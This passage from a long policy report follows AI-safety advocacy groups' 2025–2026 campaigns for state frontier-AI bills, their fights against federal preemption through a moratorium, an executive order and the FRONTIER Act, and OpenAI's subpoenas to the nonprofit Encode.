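LB 1083 did not pass either. The legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17, three days after the governor approved LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026) shows that legislators had added parts of Bostar's LB 1185 to that bill. Of the three approaches to AI before the committee, Google supported Bostar's.

Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, not counting their own staff's time, according to the Examiner. That is about $20,000 a month. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid its outside lobbyists roughly twice as much per month in 2024, but that covered both California's SB 1047 and federal work. The Examiner called the Nebraska sum considerable for a state campaign, which seems fair for a state of about two million people. For that money, the groups got a hearing and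 a friendly committee, but no frontier provisions.

The extent of the White House's involvement in this is uncertain. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spoken to lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to push for changes. Some sources described this as improper pressure, while another said the bills came up in broader conversations about the president's priorities. Storer did not comment, and the committee gave no reason for replacing her text.

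### Tennessee

The evidence is much better in Tennessee, because the Senate sponsor publicly described what happened. Senator Ken Yager told a committee on April 7 that the White House had suggested an amendment to SB 2171 and that a phone call that morning had led to it. He said the bill would no longer regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and would apply only to chatbots.

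The White House had told Fiefia that nothing could fix his bill, but it offered Yager a way to save part of his. This was consistent with its proposal for federal legislation, which would leave room for some state rules to protect children. The groups had combined child safety and frontier safety so that one would help the other, but this made the frontier half easy to remove.

The House version, HB 1898, seems to have kept its rules for both AI developers and chatbot providers for longer. On April 13, the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste wrote to representatives opposing the bill because it would make both groups publish details of their safety plans (CCAGW 2026). The House voted 94–0 for HB 1898, the best result for any of these bills in a Republican-led chamber. But the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, so representatives could vote for a popular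 bill with little risk that it would become law and annoy the White House.

### Michigan

Michigan's HB 4668, which Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, came before the other three. Michigan is a less typical case because Republicans controlled only the state House, and Democrats held the Senate and governorship. The bill needed votes from both parties, and it has not come close to passing.

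It is unclear what part Encode or the Secure AI Project played in Michigan. The Examiner's account of their campaigns does not include the state, and Axios reports no White House intervention against Lightner's bill. Most state bills fail even without federal opposition, and Lightner's stalled too. Fiefia's and Yager's bills might also have failed without it, although both had more support before the White House stepped in.

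### What conservative critics objected to

The most common objection was cost. State Senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in the Republican primary, told AP that HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." The trade association NetChoice (2026) told Tennessee senators that SB 2171 would burden start-ups and small businesses most. NetChoice's claim is weak because the bill covered developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and large chatbot providers, according to the Memphis Flyer, and few start-ups fall into either group.

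McCay's point is stronger as a worry about Utah's reputation than about compliance costs. HB 286 applied to large developers wherever they were based, so a company would have gained nothing by leaving Utah, and California already required most of the same paperwork. The bill's conservative defenders also stressed how little it did. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) pointed out that the bill created no new agency and did not let private citizens sue.

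Some conservatives distrusted both the bill and the White House. In *Why the White House Wants Utah’s AI Transparency Bill Dead*, Conservative Ladies of America argued that companies could not protect minors without finding out who was a minor, which would mean age verification and tracking, and eventually a digital identity system. The group also accused the Trump administration of trying to centralize control of AI.

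HB 286 did not mention age verification. A company could have met its duties by applying the same safeguards to everyone, since the child protection plan covered how a chatbot behaved, not who could log in. But the company would also have had to report incidents in which a chatbot seriously harmed a minor within 15 days of discovering them, and it would need to know a user's age to recognize one. The fear of age verification was exaggerated but not baseless. It fits the text that replaced Storer's bill in Nebraska much better, because that text required age checks and the two groups' original bill did not.

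The Examiner's main complaint was that outsiders with liberal ties were dividing Republican states from a Republican president. It quoted Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, who advised skepticism toward conservatives who move left as liberal money reaches their organizations. Watson wrote this as a general warning in 2021, before any of these bills existed, and was not writing about Fiefia, Storer or Yager.

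### Did lawmakers come to the groups?

The Secure AI Project answered that elected officials often approached it, because voters wanted safeguards. This is believable in Fiefia's case, since he had worked on AI at Google and kept campaigning on the issue after the White House had made that politically damaging for a Republican.

The answer is harder to check for the other two sponsors. According to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal, Yager said he acted because Tennessee families were worried, and that the choice was easy with nine in ten voters in favor. That figure matches the poll the groups' Tennessee campaign was promoting, so his evidence of public demand apparently came from the people asking him for the bill, though he may already have cared about the subject.

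The March letter to Trump is the best support for the groups' answer. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) counts more than 50 signers from 22 states, far more states than the Examiner found the two groups lobbying in. One signer, Representative Thad Claggett of Ohio, had his own bill to bar the state from treating AI as a legal person. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was also pushing for AI rules against the White House's wishes, and his bill passed the state Senate before the House speaker refused to take it up. Encode and the Secure AI Project supplied money, lobbyists and probably bill text in three states, but Republican interest in regulating AI extended beyond their campaigns.

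## How have the groups fought federal attempts to override state AI laws?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. The bill moved under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, so it could pass without Democratic votes. The clause would have made California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both still pending, almost pointless.

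### The ten-year moratorium

Encode fought the moratorium as one of four groups leading a coalition concerned mostly with children. The others were Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families; Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children; and the Young People's Alliance. Common Sense Media (2025) announced the coalition's first letter, backed by 77 organizations, on May 21. By June 28 the coalition had more than 140 organizations, according to Encode AI (2025).

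The coalition wrote little about frontier models in its letters. It warned that the ban would block state bills on sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblowers, and only the whistleblower bills had much to do with the sponsors' own work. This emphasis was sensible because senators of either party could more easily defend a law against deepfakes of schoolchildren than one about biological weapons.

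According to the press release *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode also helped organize a letter from state legislators, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Common Sense Media and others. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat.

Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns on technology and corporate power, ran a parallel coalition. Demand Progress (2025) says its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. The group also worked with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track senators' votes and alert their constituents.

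| Date | Organizers | Signers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 organizations | House moratorium |
| June 2025 | Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Transparency Coalition and others | More than 260 state legislators | Moratorium in the budget bill |
| June 2025 | Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | More than 140 organizations | Senate moratorium |
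| By July 2025 | Demand Progress | More than 140 organizations | Senate moratorium |
| November 2025 | Demand Progress | More than 250 organizations | Ban proposed for the defense bill |

The two coalitions of more than 140 probably overlapped, so adding their numbers would overstate the opposition. The largest letter, in November, came from Demand Progress, not Encode.

Encode also made a more technical argument against the Senate's version, which tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who decides what a budget bill may contain, had senators clarify that the ban applied only to $500 million in new funds. Encode replied that a state taking any of the new money would still risk losing its whole share of the existing $42.5 billion program. It also warned that the ban would push states to let private citizens sue under every future AI law, an argument suited to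 Republicans because businesses usually dislike such suits.

The Senate struck the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. By then its supporters had shortened it to five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because nearly all the moratorium's supporters must have voted to strike it once it was clearly going to lose.

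It is hard to say how much Encode contributed to this. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from many advocacy groups, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), and the opponents included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* also lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The governors probably influenced Republican senators more than any nonprofit did. Encode did reach at least one of those senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who shared its coalition's letter three days before the vote.

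Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium. In an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he wrote that without a federal plan it would bring "the worst of both worlds". He left room for federal preemption if Congress had something to replace state laws, and most of the later disagreement among advocates is about what that replacement would have to be.

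### The second attempt

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders wanted to use the annual defense bill (NDAA), which Congress nearly always passes, to ban enforcement of state AI laws. President Trump backed the idea the next day, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

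Opponents mostly repeated the tactics that had worked in the summer. Demand Progress sent the letter from more than 250 groups, and more than 290 state lawmakers wrote their own, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of attorneys general told Congress that rushing into broad preemption could leave states unable to respond quickly to new dangers.

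On December 2, Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but that his party was still looking at other places for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the industry's rushed attempts had "activated a movement". The opposition was easier to assemble the second time because the letters, signers and arguments already existed.

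### The executive order of December 11, 2025

After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to an executive order. A draft had already leaked in November, and objections in Congress, including from Republicans, delayed the order, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

He gave three reasons in the text, which the government published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. Some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models, for which he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. And some state laws reached beyond the state's own borders. He then gave officials these instructions:

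- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was otherwise unlawful.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and pick out those that the task force should consider.
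- States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" money from the $42.5 billion broadband program, meaning funds for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants, under which a state with an offending law could promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted.
- Within 90 days of the list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
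- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The list and the FCC proceeding threatened frontier laws most directly, because those laws mostly require reporting and disclosure. The list had to include any law that might violate the First Amendment by compelling a developer to disclose information. NetChoice had made much the same free speech argument against the RAISE Act.

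Trump also told his advisers to write a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. He said it could not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. Advisers could exempt other topics later. These limits were not in the leaked draft.

None of the exemptions protected a frontier law, and they applied only to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits or the broadband money. According to Mintz, the 50 or so Republican legislators who later objected to White House pressure on Utah quoted the language on child safety. The administration had opposed Utah's bill even though half of it concerned children.

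At the signing, Trump said AI companies needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). SB 53, the only frontier AI law enacted by then, did not require companies to get approval for anything.

### How the groups answered the order

Legal and consumer groups made the main constitutional argument. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project pointed out in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) agreed that the president had no power to eliminate them. State law must give way to the Constitution, federal statutes and regulations that Congress has authorized. An order telling officials to sue or write reports is none of these, so it left every state AI law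 in force.

Encode and the Secure AI Project responded to the president's order mainly by continuing to work on state bills. Within weeks, both had lobbyists in Nebraska. Their bills there, in Utah and in Tennessee tested whether Republican legislators would defy the president. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. There is little sign that the order caused the cuts to the bill that she had negotiated.

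ARI concentrated on Congress, the only body that could preempt state laws. On October 3, four days after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy had said that states would have to keep acting "unless and until there are strong federal AI safety standards" (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). The institute thus accepted, at least in principle, that a strong federal law could one day take over some of the states' work.

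The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not lead any of the 2025 letters, although it had helped write the first of the frontier bills. It had already turned to federal policy, so it had less reason to defend state laws.

State officials were better placed than Encode to fight the order in court, because a state that lost broadband money could show a judge exactly how the order had harmed it and Encode could not. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

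### What the order has done since

The order's clearest effect was in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act of 2024, the discrimination law that Trump had criticized. Before a court could rule, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, 2026, that relies on consumer notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reported. The suits probably hastened the change, but legislators had already postponed the old law once and might have softened it anyway.

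The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due by March 11, 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has published it. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the year's preemption fights covers the lawsuits, a White House framework and an FTC proposal, but does not mention a list. A delay would matter to the frontier states because both the loss of broadband money and the FCC proceeding depend on the list.

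On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its argument is a poor fit for the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to publish plans and report incidents but do not regulate how a model answers.

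None of the lawsuits in these accounts challenges a frontier safety law, although SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, which gave the task force plenty of time to sue. The argument about interstate commerce would be harder to make because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farms in other states. Politics may matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and it would be strange for the Justice Department to sue to protect them from it.

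The administration also became more worried about frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior officials were considering mandatory licensing. Suing California for requiring companies to publish safety plans would have been inconsistent with these concerns.

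### The bargain on offer in Congress

The White House published its plan for legislation on March 20, 2026. Under the plan, Congress would override state AI laws to avoid "fifty discordant" standards. In return, the plan offers protections for children, communities and creators, which *The Patchwork Myth*, an essay in the conservative magazine *Commonplace*, describes as minimal.

The essay questioned whether the problem was so large. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies found that states enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. This is a more useful count than the 1,000-plus bills that supporters of preemption prefer to cite, since most of those bills never become law. It is less informative about frontier developers, which might reasonably worry about a few demanding laws.

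Supporters of preemption had their own coalition. In January, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws while it wrote a lasting federal framework. Nobody would have been regulating in the meantime, which was the main complaint about the 2025 moratorium.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had moved her to act. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office presented the draft as a way to make the best state rules national. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside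 audits every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a ten-day violation could cost more than three times the highest fine for a violation in New York or Illinois.

The draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would also affect laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labeling AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

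Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software trade groups supported it, but the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it could not be the basis for a productive dialogue. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

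### Whether to trade state laws for federal ones

The draft forced advocates to decide what they would accept in exchange for giving up state laws. They could avoid the question in 2025 because the moratorium offered nothing in return.

In a July 2025 letter to Trump, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, Demand Progress declared that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". When House lawmakers later released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including SEIU and Public Citizen, asked congressional leaders to reject it. They argued that only the states were protecting the public, that state legislators had deliberately kept their laws similar, and that the draft would freeze this work for three years just as AI was advancing fastest, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject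 AI Preemption Bill*. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also opposed any preemption of the states' power to regulate AI.

The argument that state laws are similar is right for frontier safety, where the three states share definitions and thresholds, but weaker for AI as a whole, as Colorado's law showed. The groups seem to oppose preemption mainly because they distrust Congress, which has often promised technology laws and failed to pass them. If a federal law preempted the states and Congress then neglected it, the public would be worse off.

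Bullock makes the fullest case for a trade. He thinks that advanced AI may soon need serious regulation, that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers for it, and that the government needs years to build up that capacity. He also argues that state laws are weaker than they look. In Illinois, developers will pick and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. California cannot make xAI improve the thin, general safety framework it published. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and set minimum standards could fix both problems.

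He still judged the June draft worse than nothing because of its preemption clause. The clause's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so it was unclear which state laws the courts would strike down. He proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which states would give up only their laws on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He expected most of the AI safety community to support such a bill or at least stop opposing it.

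ARI also wanted a strong federal law, but not on these terms. Carson called limiting the states "a generational mistake". ARI had earlier argued that Congress takes years to update a statute even when everyone agrees on the change, while California passes hundreds of laws a year. Without an agency that had the power to revise it, a federal standard would therefore soon be out of date, and the states could not fill its gaps.

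### The narrower bill

On July 23, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier rules. The preemption clause now covered only new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which was close to Bullock's one-to-one trade. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, and says that states could keep laws on child safety and on their own use of AI.

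| Proposal | State laws it would override | What the federal government would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years and later five | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that go beyond a light national standard | Limited protections for children, communities and creators |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years | Require safety plans, incident reports and audits by licensed auditors |
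| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws, including California's | Require tests and independent evaluation; ask a judge to halt a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new AI |

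The federal rules in the bargain were also stronger than any state law. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed evaluator to judge continuously whether its safeguards were good enough, not just whether it had followed its own plan. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. ARI had said SB 53 lacked roughly these powers, and Newsom's experts proposed similar ones for California in November.

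Several earlier critics changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. In *What They're Saying*, another release from the office, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Nathan Calvin of Encode described it as "meaningfully better" than the draft and "a step in the right direction", but said that important issues remained.

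A sponsor's release includes only favorable comments, so it is a poor guide to overall opinion. This one quotes none of the other groups that sponsored California's bills. Secure AI Now, which is on its list, is a separate group from the Secure AI Project. The release also leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI agreed that the bill had improved but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

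AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes outside audits, supports the bill but asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and evaluators, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the states lost their powers on the day the bill became law, developers might face weaker oversight than they do now for a year or more.

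An author on the forum LessWrong raised another concern in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill creates a new under secretary of commerce to run the system but does little to fund or staff the office, which the author expected to be "unprepared" and "underpowered". The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the federal law would miss those models, and the states could no longer step in. That makes the trade much riskier, and Congress could fix it by letting the under secretary lower the thresholds too.

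Anthropic began showing lawmakers its own draft of a federal AI safety bill in October. The draft would require tests and independent evaluation, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would override some state laws, including in California, where Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with the draft if the draft counts as strong. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

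### After the midterm elections

On September 24, nearly half of the state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately without preempting the states, according to Steele (2026), in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*. The November election made their request much more likely to shape a bill. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, Lau and colleagues report, and will take control of both chambers in January.

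Trahan released an outline of her revised bill on November 19. Under its "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. This would remove most of the reason for the dispute among advocates, since states could keep their stronger protections under federal rules. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's bill, might be satisfied. Keith reported that Fiefia told the December 1 panel in Washington that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, however, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

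A federal floor raises a practical problem, because someone must decide which law is more protective. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but its definition of an incident is narrower than the one its legislature first passed. If the federal law had a longer deadline and a broader definition, a court could reasonably call either law more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear how she would settle such cases.

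Floor preemption also gives the technology industry much less reason to support the bill. Companies wanted a single national standard, and CCIA's members would still have to track legislation in 50 states. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce a new bill with or without his support. She may be able to pass it through the House on Democratic votes, but Trump could veto it, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

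## Why did OpenAI subpoena Encode, and how do the groups deal with AI companies?

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in August 2025 and said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk was behind the group. Encode thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate a critic. Their dispute began eight months earlier over OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, and only later came to involve California's SB 53.

### Encode's case against the restructuring

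OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI about as capable as people, benefit all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 the business proposed to sideline the nonprofit's board, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025). Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI, was already suing the company. He asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction to stop the change until a trial.

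On December 29 Encode filed an amicus brief, a document in which someone outside a lawsuit advises the judge. Encode wrote about the public interest, which judges consider before they grant an injunction. Encode (2024) argued that OpenAI's charity had made binding commitments to the public to develop safe and beneficial technology, and that ending the charity's control would undermine them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the effort, according to a press release Encode (2024) issued that day.

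Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. But she also said the public interest probably justified an early trial. Encode had made a similar argument, though its brief may not have influenced her, since Delaware's attorney general had also filed one.

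Encode also campaigned outside court. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a lead author of Not For Private Gain, a public campaign against the restructuring. On August 4, 2025, the campaign's lead authors and two other groups published another open letter, with more than 100 signers. Encode announced it in *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* (2025). By then OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the critics thought its plans were too opaque to confirm this. They asked seven questions, including whether board members had financial conflicts and what would happen to the limits on investors' profits. Calvin accused OpenAI of "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future".

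### What the subpoenas demanded

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. In early August, OpenAI served Calvin with two, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

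OpenAI later published its nine requests for documents, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed. Six concerned Musk, people or companies connected to him, or his offer to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Two of these also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's donors, to which Musk had given money years earlier. The other three requests were much broader:

- documents showing every source of Encode's money, with amounts and dates
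- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

The last request was the most troubling for Encode because legislators were still negotiating SB 53. Calvin said it would have required him to hand over private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was meant partly to protect whistleblowers, and some of those messages could have come from them. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours that the group took new security measures because it feared its conversations with legislators would leak.

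OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics of its restructuring, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); the campaign group Ekō; and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article, counts at least seven recipients. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

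### OpenAI's explanation

Calvin described the subpoena publicly on October 10, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine in litigation and that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing its brief. He found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding.

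Kwon also disputed Calvin's account of the delivery. He said OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He explained the request for "all" documents about SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. He added that OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only commented on how to make it match other standards.

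That last claim is only formally true. OpenAI registered no position, but Calvin said the change OpenAI requested in its letter to Newsom could have exempted the company from the main requirements.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed reply to Kwon. Page had helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral, but several of his points are easy to check:

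- Encode was not a party to the lawsuit, and nonprofits often file amicus briefs without receiving subpoenas.
- Encode's brief already included information about who had funded it.
- LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief in the Musk case but received subpoenas anyway.
- Some requests to LASST concerned SB 1047 and another California bill.

Page accepted that OpenAI had a right to look for some evidence about Musk. The company had filed its own claims accusing him of harassment, and outsiders might have had relevant documents. But Page objected that the requests were far too broad for that purpose.

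OpenAI had some reason to suspect a link between Encode and Musk. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, and Calvin had worked on that bill at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose president, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's company xAI. But Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody at the group had ever spoken to him, and OpenAI has published nothing that contradicts this.

OpenAI's choice of recipients suggests that it was more interested in opponents of its restructuring than in supporters of SB 53. All four groups that Page named had campaigned against the restructuring. He did not name the Secure AI Project or Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 53 with Encode. Kwon pointed out that the Midas Project's subpoena did not mention the bill. Calvin's charge of intimidation is therefore more plausible if applied to the restructuring campaign than to SB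 53, but OpenAI's demand for all of Encode's documents on the bill is hard to excuse in either case.

OpenAI may not have intended to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests as reasonable instead of blaming the lawyers.

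### How the dispute ended

Encode gave OpenAI no documents. Calvin said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that the group had formally declined because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been civil and that the time for gathering evidence had run out. OpenAI could have asked a judge to force Encode to comply, but there is no sign that it did. It probably thought the documents weren't worth the effort or expected to lose.

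Calvin also wrote that a magistrate judge had criticized how OpenAI gathered evidence, but he was referring to the wider case against Musk. On August 29, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and Meta's possible part in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). OpenAI had asked Encode about the same offer in its subpoena. No judge seems to have ruled on OpenAI's demands to Encode.

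The publicity hurt OpenAI more than the subpoenas hurt Encode. Calvin's thread drew about 6 million views, according to Revanur. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his career by speaking up, but that "this doesn't seem great". He accepted that Musk was out to get the company but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

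Encode had three full-time employees when OpenAI subpoenaed it. Lawyers represented it for free, but it could otherwise have owed thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. A group without free lawyers might have stopped criticizing OpenAI, even if it had nothing to hide.

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring, including Encode, won some of the protections they wanted. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and accepted 20 requirements to get it, according to 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps formal authority over the business and owns 26 percent of it. But the two have largely the same board members, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this "does not speak to independent decision-making". Encode had also backed Musk in court, but he had lost his case at trial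 by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

### Why Encode held back

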